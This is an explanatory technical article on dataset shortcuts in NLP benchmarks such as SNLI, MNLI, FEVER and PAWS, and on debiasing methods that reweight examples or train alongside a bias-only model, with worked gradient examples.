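# Model-based and data-level debiasing for benchmarks with shortcuts

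## What is a dataset shortcut, and at which points can it be corrected?

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed collection of examples with known answers that researchers use to train and evaluate models. Building one often introduces dataset artefacts, which are regularities unrelated to the task. A dataset shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer (the label) within the dataset but is not part of the task. A model that relies on the shortcut can score well on test examples from the same source and fail on examples from elsewhere. Methods that reduce this reliance are usually called debiasing, where "bias" means the misleading regularity, not social prejudice. Some change the data, while others leave the data unchanged and change how the model learns from them.

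### Natural language inference and its artefacts

Much of the research concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. If the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", the label is entailment, because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The hypothesis that the same men are lying asleep would be a contradiction, and the hypothesis that they are playing for prize money would be neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

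The soccer pair comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the corpus. Its premises are existing photo captions, and its hypotheses were written by some 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs and premises from ten genres, including government reports, fiction and telephone calls. Only five genres appear in the training data, so MNLI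 has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the rest.

Having workers write a sentence for each label is a cheap way to get fluent sentences and equal numbers of each label. But workers who have to invent many false sentences will look for a quick method, and negating something is about the quickest. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. In SNLI, for example, the contradiction for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks is that she is not taking money for any of them. The link is far from perfect. In the MNLI development data, Williams and colleagues found that 48% of pairs with a negation were contradictions, compared with roughly a third of pairs in the whole corpus.

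Annotators can write an entailed hypothesis quickly by deleting words from the premise or making it vaguer. Gururangan and colleagues treated each sentence as a bag of words and found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses are fully contained in their premise, against 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Complete overlap is therefore uncommon, but if the three labels are equally frequent, about 96% of the pairs that show it are entailments. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer and often add a purpose or a cause. The annotation instructions may partly explain these patterns. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a model entailment for a caption about two dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment.

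The problem is the proportions, which let a model get the answer right for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. They don't make any individual pair wrong, and the pair about the woman with the bamboo sticks is still a case of contradiction.

### Classifiers that never receive the premise

If the hypothesis alone predicts the label, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should beat chance. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple program that classifies text from its words and word pairs, on hypotheses only. It reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI, 53.9% on matched MNLI and 52.3% on mismatched MNLI. Always choosing the most frequent label scores 34% to 35% on these datasets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test at the same time with a neural sentence encoder. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, they reported 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5%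 and 55.2% on the two MNLI development sets.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten NLI datasets, and their classifier beat the most-frequent-label baseline on six. On one of the six, which researchers had converted automatically from another language task, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a full model was 80.6%. Its largest gains over the baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses workers wrote on request.

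The result holds for stronger models too. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to the language model BERT, does well on SNLI and MNLI from the hypothesis alone. Both datasets remain in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024) includes them in a study of NLI for large language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still starts from a hypothesis-only baseline.

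Ordinary knowledge of the world could also explain these numbers, since some sentences are implausible whatever the premise. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, using FEVER, a dataset in which a model must decide whether a passage of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, where chance is 33.3%. They then trained a simpler claim-only classifier twice, once with word representations learnt from a large body of text and once with random ones, which hold no outside knowledge. Accuracy was 57.3% with the learnt representations and only fell to 54.1% with the random ones, so most of the effect seems to come from the dataset. For example, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims are in claims labelled "refutes".

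A second caution is that a classifier of this kind shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a model given both sentences uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer or no answer.

### Five tests that break the shortcut

An in-distribution test comes from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut still works there. In debiasing research, an out-of-domain test is one built to break or reverse the link between the shortcut and the label. Five such tests recur in this literature.

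**HANS** targets word overlap in NLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is made from the premise's own words. That rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". If the judge and the actor are swapped in the premise, the rule still predicts entailment, which is now wrong. HANS also tests two narrower rules, that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words and that it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. The second of these fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, the dataset has ten sentence templates with 1,000 examples each, and the rule fails in half of the templates. A model that always answers "entailment" therefore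 scores 50% overall, so the score on the non-entailment half matters most.

**MNLI-hard** targets cues in the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues kept only the examples from the MNLI test sets that their hypothesis-only fastText classifier got wrong. Neutral pairs containing a negation tend to remain. In one such pair from the MNLI development data, the premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis adds that the money was still not enough to solve the problem. The set is hard relative to one simple classifier, and it still contains artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that once the contradictions containing "no" are removed, the word mostly appears with the other two labels, which is a new artefact in the opposite direction.

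**FEVER-Symmetric** removes the correlation between a claim's wording and its label. Schuster and colleagues started with pairs such as the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and an evidence passage that describes him as English. They wrote a second claim and a second passage in which he is American, then paired each claim with both passages. Each claim is true according to one passage and false according to the other, so a classifier that sees only the claim scores exactly 50%. They did this by hand for 239 original pairs, which produced 956 pairs in total. The test has a second version, and papers such as *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) report both, so scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same version.

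**PAWS** makes word overlap an unreliable cue in a different task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" have identical words but different meanings. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) produced such pairs by swapping words, using a language model to control the swaps and filter out unnatural results. For part of the data, they also translated sentences into German and back, which mostly yields paraphrases with a different word order. Five people judged each pair. Debiasing researchers typically train models on Quora Question Pairs, about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and test them on the part of PAWS from the same source.

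**VQA-CP** is a re-split of the visual question answering (VQA) data, which consists of questions about images. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) observed in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that models for the original data tend to answer "white" to questions about colour and "2" to questions about number, whatever the picture shows. They grouped the examples by the question's opening words and its answer, and assigned each whole group to either training or testing. As a result, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A baseline that gives the most common training answer for each question type drops from 32.1% on version 2 of the original data to 8.8% on the re-split version.

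The papers that introduced the tests also ran ordinary models on them, without any debiasing:

| Test | Shortcut | Model | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | word overlap means entailment | four models, including BERT | near 100% (entailment half) | under 10% in most cases (non-entailment half) |
| MNLI-hard (matched) | cues in the hypothesis | ESIM, a pre-BERT network | 86.2% (examples fastText got right) | 59.3% |
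| FEVER-Symmetric | cues in the claim | BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| PAWS (Quora part) | word overlap means paraphrase | BERT | over 90% | 33% |
| VQA-CP v2 | usual answer for the question type | SAN, an attention network | 52.0% | 25.0% |

The drops are large, but the figures should not be compared between tests, because chance accuracy differs. On FEVER-Symmetric, 58.3% is only a little above the 50% expected from random guessing. On PAWS, BERT got 33%, and a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%, because about 31% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are true paraphrases. The shortcut is useless on FEVER-Symmetric, whereas it points to the wrong answer on many examples in the other tests, so a model that had learnt to predict the opposite of the shortcut would gain on those examples but not on FEVER-Symmetric.

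### Changing the data or changing the training

Shortcuts can first be corrected during data collection. Gururangan and colleagues suggest varying the instructions to workers, or running a simple classifier during collection to flag sentences that use an overused pattern. These measures can't remove every shortcut, because some reflect how language works rather than how crowdworkers write. Zhou and Bansal (2020) note in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* that sentences sharing most of their words naturally tend to entail one another. Once a dataset exists, researchers can alter either its examples or what the model does with them.

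Zhou and Bansal call these "data-level" and "model-level" debiasing. Their data-level techniques are repeating training examples that go against the shortcut and adding synthetic ones, while their model-level techniques change the network and its training. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, similarly distinguish "data-centric" methods, which manipulate the data and then train in the standard way, from "model-centric" methods, which modify the architecture, the optimisation or the training procedure. Below, data-level debiasing means adding, removing, editing or repeating examples, and model-based debiasing means changing the training objective or procedure without changing the examples.

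One very common technique, making some examples count for more in training, fits both definitions. Training adjusts a model step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A researcher can multiply the loss on the chosen examples by a weight, which Ravichander and colleagues class as model-centric. Zhou and Bansal instead repeat examples so that the model sees them more often, which they class as data-level. On average, the two methods have the same effect on the gradient, which is the direction and size of each adjustment.

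Ten examples are enough to see why. Suppose ten hypotheses contain the word "not". Nine belong to contradictions and one to a neutral pair, which is the counterexample: the shortcut points to the wrong label. To keep the arithmetic short, let the model have a single adjustable number *s*, which sets the probability *p* that it gives to contradiction whenever "not" appears, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Under the standard loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), the gradient with respect to *s* is *p* − 1 for each contradiction and *p* for the counterexample. Ordinary training averages over the ten:

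[9(*p* − 1) + *p*] / 10 = *p* − 0.9

If the model starts undecided, at *p* = 0.5, the gradient is −0.4. Training moves against the gradient, so *p* rises until it reaches 0.9, which is exactly the strength of the shortcut in the data.

Now give the counterexample a weight of 9, leave the others at 1, and divide by the total weight of 18:

[9 × 1 × (*p* − 1) + 9 × *p*] / 18 = *p* − 0.5

At *p* = 0.5 the gradient is zero, and the word "not" no longer pushes the prediction either way.

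Resampling leaves the loss unchanged and draws examples at random in proportion to the same weights. Each contradiction is drawn with probability 1/18 and the counterexample with probability 9/18, so the expected gradient is 9 × (1/18) × (*p* − 1) + (9/18) × *p*, which is again *p* − 0.5. Copying the counterexample until it appears nine times in a list of eighteen has the same effect. For any network, if example *i* has gradient *g*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, weighting the loss and resampling both give Σ*w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ on average.

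The 9 can be computed with a bias-only model, a deliberately limited model that predicts from the shortcut, instead of counted by hand. In the weighting scheme that Ravichander and colleagues test, each example gets a weight proportional to one minus the probability that this model assigns to the correct label. Here the model would give contradiction a probability of 0.9. Each of the nine contradictions then gets 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the counterexample gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is nine times as much.

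The method of Schuster and colleagues falls between data-level and model-based debiasing. They compute weights from phrase counts in the claims before training, without a second model, which resembles data preparation, but they apply the weights in the loss. Weighting reduces the share of "did not" occurrences labeled "refutes" from 83% to 35%, close to the one third expected of a phrase with no predictive value.

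The equivalence between weighting and resampling holds on average, not at every step. If the model trains on one example at a time, weighting occasionally produces a step nine times the normal size, while resampling produces steps of normal size, about half of them on the counterexample. Implementation can also break the equivalence. The formula in Ravichander and colleagues divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the current minibatch, the small group of examples used for one step, so with a minibatch of one the weight cancels out and has no effect. The argument also covers only objectives that multiply each example's loss by a fixed number. In a product of experts, which multiplies the class probabilities of two models and renormalises them, the effect on each example changes as the main model learns, and no fixed resampling can reproduce that.

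### What reweighting cannot supply

Removing an example is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so filtering belongs with repetition and reweighting. Adding and editing examples form a separate group because they can introduce sentences that were not in the data, which no choice of weights can do. This grouping seems more useful than dividing methods into data-level and model-based ones. A new objective can use the researcher's belief about which feature to distrust, but the model still learns everything about the task itself from the examples it already had. If all ten hypotheses with "not" had been contradictions, there would have been no example to give a weight of 9.

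Real datasets are almost as skewed as the toy example. In the MNLI training data, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 cases that support the word-overlap rule (89%) and 261 counterexamples (11%). Giving each counterexample a weight of about 8.3 would balance the two groups. But 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning that this pattern means contradiction, without learning anything about word order or grammar. About half of the extra weight would then go to teaching another shortcut.

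Among the 400,000 pairs in the Quora data, Zhang and colleagues found only about 1,000 with exactly the same words, and 20% of those are not paraphrases. Giving these roughly 200 counterexamples more weight would only increase the influence of the same few pairs on the model, whereas adding new examples gives it more counterexamples to learn from. Adding about 12,000 PAWS training pairs, roughly 8,000 of them non-paraphrases, raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 33% to 85% without lowering its accuracy on the Quora data.

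That gain depends on the model being able to use the relevant information. A bag-of-words model, which has no access to word order, failed on PAWS even after training on it. The new training pairs also came from the same procedure as the test pairs, so part of the gain may reflect familiarity with the procedure. For example, Zhou and Bansal found that 500 synthetic NLI pairs greatly improved accuracy on tests built by the same procedure but did not improve accuracy on natural counterexamples.

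Good new examples are also expensive. PAWS needed five human judgements for every pair. Schuster and colleagues wrote their 239 symmetric sets by hand, and turned to reweighting because they judged that a training set of the same kind would cost too much.

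## How does training alongside a bias-only model work?

In 2019 three groups of researchers published similar ways to use knowledge of a shortcut without collecting new examples. Each group trained a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the shortcut, and used its predictions while training the main model. In the version common to all three, the two models form an ensemble, and the loss is computed on their combined prediction. The bias-only model already accounts for what the shortcut can predict, so the main model can reduce the loss further only by learning something else. At test time the researchers used only the main model.

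The three papers are Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer's *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), He, Zha and Wang's *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) and Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson's *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019). Their main models were BERT and older, smaller networks, but later work still refers to the approach. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, lists it first among debiasing methods.

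### Building the bias-only model

Researchers build their knowledge of the shortcut into the bias-only model. To capture cues in the hypothesis, they only need to withhold the premise. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues trained a linear classifier on five features, including whether every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Overlap can separate entailment from neutral and contradiction but can't separate those two from each other, so they forced the classifier to give both the same probability. For questions about images, their bias-only model received only the question type, one of 65 categories such as "What color is". The bias-only model can be any kind of predictor. For a reading-comprehension dataset, they scored each sentence of a passage by the distinctive words it shared with the question.

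He et al. compared three bias-only models on SNLI, where always choosing the most frequent label scores 34.2%. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis reached 61.8%. A classifier with handcrafted features for overlap, negation and length reached 76.7%, and one given both sentences as bags of words reached 81.2%. They assume an example probably contains an artefact if such a limited model gets it right, though they concede a bag of words also holds real information about meaning.

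He and colleagues reject the more direct approach of deleting the shortcut from the input, because the same words often matter for the task. A model can't judge whether "She is not taking money" contradicts a premise if the "not" is missing. The main model therefore still receives the complete sentences, and debiasing has to correct the relation between the word and the label.

Clark and colleagues train the bias-only model first and then freeze it, as do He and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train both models at once, which they consider more convenient, and report results similar to Clark and colleagues'. Their hypothesis-only model can be a small branch on top of the main model's sentence encoder. They stop the branch's loss from changing any shared part, because it would otherwise teach the encoder the shortcut. They also handle several shortcuts at once by multiplying in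 the predictions of a separate bias-only model for each.

### Why the two predictions are multiplied

The usual ensemble is a product of experts, a method that Geoffrey Hinton devised for training several models together. If the main model gives label *k* the probability *p*(*k*) and the bias-only model gives it *b*(*k*), the ensemble's probability is

*q*(*k*) = *b*(*k*) × *p*(*k*) / Σ *b*(*j*) × *p*(*j*)

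where the sum runs over all labels *j*. Clark and colleagues derive the product from an assumption about the data. Let *s* be the shortcut in an example, *r* everything else in the example and *c* the label. The assumption is that *s* and *r* are independent given *c*. Among contradictions, for instance, the presence of "not" must reveal nothing about the rest of the pair. Then:

P(*c* | *s*, *r*) ∝ P(*c* | *r*) × P(*s* | *c*, *r*)

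= P(*c* | *r*) × P(*s* | *c*)

∝ P(*c* | *r*) × P(*c* | *s*) / P(*c*)

The first line is Bayes' rule, the second applies the assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again to P(*s* | *c*). The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We can omit factors that are the same for every label because they cancel when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

The goal is to learn P(*c* | *r*), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. A model can't be trained on this directly, because there is usually no way to remove the shortcut from a sentence and keep the rest. But the left-hand side, which is how labels depend on the whole example, can be learned from the training data, and the bias-only model estimates P(*c* | *s*). If the product of the two models has to match the left-hand side, the main model has to supply the missing factor.

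Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives contradiction, neutral and entailment probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The main model, drawing on the rest of the pair, gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling gives about 0.82, 0.14 and 0.05, so the ensemble predicts contradiction. That is the best guess on data where "not" usually accompanies contradiction, but the main model's own prediction of neutral is better on data without that link.

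The derivation ends with a division by P(*c*), the frequency of each label. Clark and colleagues omit this division and give a different reason for each task. The labels in MNLI are equally frequent, so dividing would change nothing. In reading comprehension, their bias-only model can't easily learn label frequencies. In visual question answering, they want the main model to ignore how common each answer is.

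On other datasets the omission matters, because P(*c* | *r*) and P(*c* | *s*) both already reflect the label frequencies. A plain product therefore counts them twice, and training compensates by removing them from the main model. If 80% of training examples have one of two labels and nothing else in an example helps predict its label, the main model settles at 50% for each label instead of 80% and 20%. This lowers accuracy if the test set has the same label frequencies as the training data. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) therefore keeps the label frequencies as a separate term, which enters the ensemble's prediction only once.

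The independence assumption is harder to defend. McCoy and colleagues found that about half of the MNLI pairs that break the word-overlap rule have a negation only in the premise. That share is presumably much larger than among other pairs that aren't entailments. Knowing the shortcut therefore reveals something about the rest of the pair, even when the label is known.

### The gradient on a single example

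A network produces a raw score for each label, known as a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Let *z*(*k*) be the main model's logit for label *k*, and let *y* be the correct label. The ensemble's loss is then

−log *q*(*y*) = −log *b*(*y*) − *z*(*y*) + log Σ *b*(*k*) × e^*z*(*k*)

Since the bias-only model is frozen, the first term is constant. Differentiating the other two with respect to the correct label's logit gives *q*(*y*) − 1, the ensemble's probability for the correct label minus one. For any other label *k*, the gradient is *q*(*k*). Ordinary training has the same formulas with the main model's *p* in place of *q*.

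A main model that has learnt nothing yet gives each of the three labels a probability of one third. If the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, the ensemble's probabilities equal the bias-only model's. The gradient on the correct label's logit is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.10 if contradiction is correct, and 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 if neutral is correct. The counterexample therefore has 9.5 times as much influence as an example that follows the shortcut. In ordinary training, the gradient would be −0.67 in both cases.

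Most of the correction on the counterexample goes to contradiction, the label that the shortcut favours. The contradiction logit gets a gradient of +0.90, which pushes it down, and the entailment logit gets only +0.05. In ordinary training, both would get +0.33.

He and colleagues describe two limiting cases. When the bias-only model assigns all probability to the correct label, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. When the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, add the case in which the bias-only model assigns all probability to a wrong label. The main model then keeps receiving a gradient even after it classifies the example correctly, because it has to outweigh the bias-only model's error. They checked that MNLI contains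 such examples, because without them little would push the main model away from the shortcut.

Suppose 90 of 100 hypotheses with "not" belong to contradictions, 5 to neutral pairs and 5 to entailments. If the main model is undecided, the average gradient on the contradiction logit is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so "not" by itself no longer pushes the prediction towards contradiction. In ordinary training, the average gradient would be 0.33 − 0.9 = −0.57.

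### Weighting the loss with the same bias-only model

The bias-only model can also set a weight for each example, which leaves the main model's prediction out of the ensemble. As a baseline, Clark and colleagues multiplied the ordinary loss by 1 − *b*(*y*), the weighting that Ravichander and colleagues later tested. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues generalised this as debiased focal loss. The original focal loss reduces the weight of examples that a classifier already gets right with confidence, and their variant uses the bias-only model's confidence instead. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write the loss on one example as

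−(1 − *b*(*y*))^*γ* × log *p*(*y*)

Setting *γ* to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Clark and colleagues' weights. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues use 2 by default. Confidence regularisation instead uses the bias-only model to change the main model's training target.

The table shows the gradient on the correct label's logit in the running example. The last two columns show a later stage of training, when the main model assigns 80% probability to the correct label and 10% to each of the other two.

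| Objective | Undecided, contradiction correct | Undecided, neutral correct | 80% sure, contradiction correct | 80% sure, neutral correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Product of experts | −0.10 | −0.95 | −0.01 | −0.70 |
| Weight 1 − *b*(*y*) | −0.07 | −0.63 | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Debiased focal loss, *γ* = 2 | −0.007 | −0.60 | −0.002 | −0.18 |

The ratios matter more than the absolute sizes, because a higher learning rate can make up for a loss that is small throughout. At the start, the product and the simple weights both favour the counterexample by 9.5 to 1, while the focal loss favours it by about 90 to 1. Later, the weighted losses shrink as the main model becomes more confident, but the product still gives a gradient of −0.70 on a counterexample that the main model gets right.

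The choice of weight also determines how much of the shortcut remains. Among the 100 hypotheses with "not", the weight 1 − *b*(*y*) is 0.1 for each of the 90 contradictions and 0.95 for each of the other ten. Contradictions therefore still have 9 of the total weight of 18.5, or 49%, whereas "not" would be uninformative if each of the three labels had one third. (With only two labels, the same formula balances them exactly.) Debiased focal loss with *γ* = 2 overcorrects, leaving contradictions with only 9% of the weight. In this example, a *γ* of about 1.3 would balance the labels.

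Dividing the loss by *b*(*y*) balances them exactly, since 90/0.9 and 5/0.05 are both 100. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that this inverse weighting and the product of experts have the same ideal solution, in which the main model's output is proportional to P(*c* | *s*, *r*) / *b*(*c*). The two methods can still differ when the data are finite and the model is imperfect.

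He and colleagues also tried the crudest weighting, which removes every example that the bias-only model gets right. With the hypothesis-only model, BERT's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test was 71.2%, compared with 89.8% for the product and 90.8% for normal training. With the bag-of-words model, it was 35.8%, compared with 84.7% for the product. Removal discards most of the data and, as in MNLI-hard, leaves an artefact in the opposite direction. The product reduces this loss of data but doesn't eliminate it. Clark and colleagues note that training puts less pressure on the main model to solve examples that the bias-only model handles well, and they would prefer a method that made it solve them in some other way.

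Method names in this literature don't always match the methods. The 2026 paper *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses "product of experts" for a weighted loss that contains no product. The weight depends on the bias-only model's highest probability, regardless of which label has it. In the running example, a contradiction with "not" and a neutral pair with "not" would both get a weight based on 0.9, so the neutral pair, which is the counterexample, gains no weight relative to the examples that follow the shortcut.

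### The learned-mixin and its entropy penalty

A plain product gives the bias-only model the same influence on every example, even where something in the example shows that the shortcut is unreliable. Clark and colleagues therefore introduced the learned-mixin, which raises the bias-only probabilities to a power *g* that varies from one example to the next:

*q*(*k*) ∝ *p*(*k*) × *b*(*k*)^*g*

A function of the main model's last hidden layer sets *g* and keeps it positive, so that *g* can't reverse the shortcut. When *g* is 1, the combined prediction is the ordinary product. As *g* approaches 0, the bias-only model's effect disappears. If the bias-only model outputs probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, a *g* of 0.5 lowers the first to 0.68, and a *g* of 2 raises it to 0.99.

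On visual question answering, *g* varied much as intended. It was 5.61 for the training question "How many animals?", whose answer is the typical "2", but only 0.17 for "How many birds?", whose answer is "17". On the test data, the rank correlation between *g* and the shortcut's expected accuracy was 0.77.

The weakness is that training can reach the same loss whether or not the main model has learnt the shortcut. The ensemble gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 when the main model gives each class equal probability and *g* = 1, but also when the main model has learnt the shortcut and outputs those probabilities itself, with *g* = 0. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the ensemble's output, but in the second case the main model still uses the shortcut at test time.

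Clark and colleagues observed something close to this. On one reading-comprehension test, *g* averaged 0.13 and the learned-mixin did no better than ordinary training. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

*w* × H(*b*^*g*, rescaled to sum to one)

H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. With three labels and *g* = 0, the bias-only component is uniform and has the highest possible entropy, 1.10. In the running example, the entropy falls to 0.39 at *g* = 1 and to 0.04 at *g* = 2, so the penalty discourages switching the bias-only model off. Adding the penalty raised the average *g* in the reading-comprehension experiment from 0.13 to 5.16.

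The penalty raises *g* everywhere, including where the shortcut is wrong. For the question about the 17 birds, *g* rose from 0.17 to 1.95. Too strong a penalty would therefore undo the flexibility that the learned-mixin is meant to provide, and the right strength varies greatly. Clark and colleagues set *w* anywhere from 0.005 on synthetic data to 2.0 on reading comprehension. They chose these values using the out-of-domain tests because they had no suitable development data, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. Without such a test, there is no obvious way to choose *w*.

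### Three planted shortcuts

Clark and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in MNLI to see when each objective fails. They put a token ("0", "1" or "2", one for each label) at the start of each hypothesis, and their bias-only model read only that token. In the out-of-domain test, the token was random. The main model was a recurrent network that predates BERT.

In **Indicator**, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time. In **Excluder**, it matches only 3% of the time, so it mostly rules a label out. **Dependent** adds a second token at the end of the hypothesis. In 80% of examples the second token is "0", and the first token matches the correct label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the second token is "1" and the first is random. The second token therefore shows whether the shortcut is reliable, but the bias-only model doesn't receive it.

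Out-of-domain accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Weight 1 − *b*(*y*) | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned-mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Random tokens in training (upper bound) | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

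On Indicator, every method recovers most of the lost accuracy. On Excluder, weighting recovers only 2.3 of the 10.9 points lost. A token that rules out one label leaves the other two equally likely, so the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, and nearly all examples get the same weight. An ideal bias-only model would give the excluded label a probability of 0.03 and the other two 0.485 each. Weighting by 1 − *b*(*y*) would then raise the excluded label's share of the training signal from 3% to about 5.5%, still far from an even share of one third.

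The product multiplies in the low probability of the excluded label rather than depending on the contrast between weights, so the main model gains nothing from learning that the label is unlikely. Clark and colleagues regard the result as a general weakness of reweighting, which needs at least some examples free of the shortcut, but part of the failure seems to come from their formula. They did not test inverse weighting, which would balance the three labels here too, although only by letting 3% of the examples carry a third of the total weight.

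On Dependent, the product itself goes wrong. When the ending is "1", the first token is random, so an unbiased model would give the label that token indicates an average probability of about 33%. The main model gave it 22.5%, which shows that it still relied on the shortcut by learning to predict against it.

Over the whole training set, the first token is right about 79% of the time (0.8 × 90% plus 0.2 × 33%), so the bias-only model gives the indicated label a probability of about 0.79 whatever the ending. When the ending is "1", the token is right only 33% of the time, so 0.79 is far too high. To make the ensemble accurate on these examples, the main model has to lower its own probability for that label. If the rest of the pair were uninformative, that probability would have to fall to about 6%. The measured average is higher, presumably because the sentences usually provide good evidence.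 When the ending is "0", the token is right 90% of the time, so 0.79 is too low, and the main model would have to learn some of the shortcut to make up the difference.

The two added tokens are deliberately related even among examples with the same label, which violates the independence assumption. The learned-mixin still works because it can adjust the exponent *g*, which was 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model's probability for the indicated label was 34.5%, close to the correct value.

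Even so, the product was 8.6 points better than no debiasing on Dependent. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) argues informally that a related correction, based on the same independence assumption, usually helps even when the assumption is false. But the gap between the product and the learned-mixin shows that violating the assumption can still hurt performance.

Clark and colleagues knew exactly which token to give the bias-only model. In a similar test on SNLI, He and colleagues planted the label's name at the start of the hypothesis, but their bias-only model was an ordinary hypothesis-only model, as if they knew only roughly where the shortcut was. When the planted word was right for 90% of training examples, normally trained models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the debiased ones never lost more than about 5. The debiased models started from a lower accuracy, however,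 because the hypothesis-only model had also absorbed useful information that the main model then failed to learn fully. When the planted word was right for every training example, no method did better than guessing, because the bias-only model was always right and the main model therefore received no gradient.

### Overconfident bias-only models

The derivation requires the bias-only model to give correct probabilities, not just the right label. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that labels it gives a 90% probability are correct nine times in ten. Xiong and colleagues found that bias-only models in this literature often aren't calibrated.

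Suppose that the shortcut indicates contradiction with probability 0.7 and the other two labels with 0.15 each, but the bias-only model outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Suppose also that the rest of the pair indicates contradiction with probability 0.6 and the other labels with 0.2 each. The correct prediction from all the evidence gives contradiction 0.875. The main model's ideal output is that distribution divided by the bias-only output and rescaled to sum to 1, which gives contradiction only 0.28 and the other labels 0.36 each. The main model therefore predicts the wrong label even though the shortcut and the rest of the pair both favour contradiction. If the bias-only model were calibrated, the main model would give contradiction the correct 0.6.

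Xiong and colleagues prove two results for tasks with two equally frequent labels. First, once the bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a threshold, larger errors make the debiased model agree less often with the prediction from the real evidence. The threshold is lower when the right label is uncertain, as in NLI, where people often disagree. Second, the debiased model departs from the best in-distribution prediction exactly when the bias-only model assigns the predicted label a higher probability than all the evidence together supports. An overconfident bias-only model can therefore also lower accuracy on the ordinary test.

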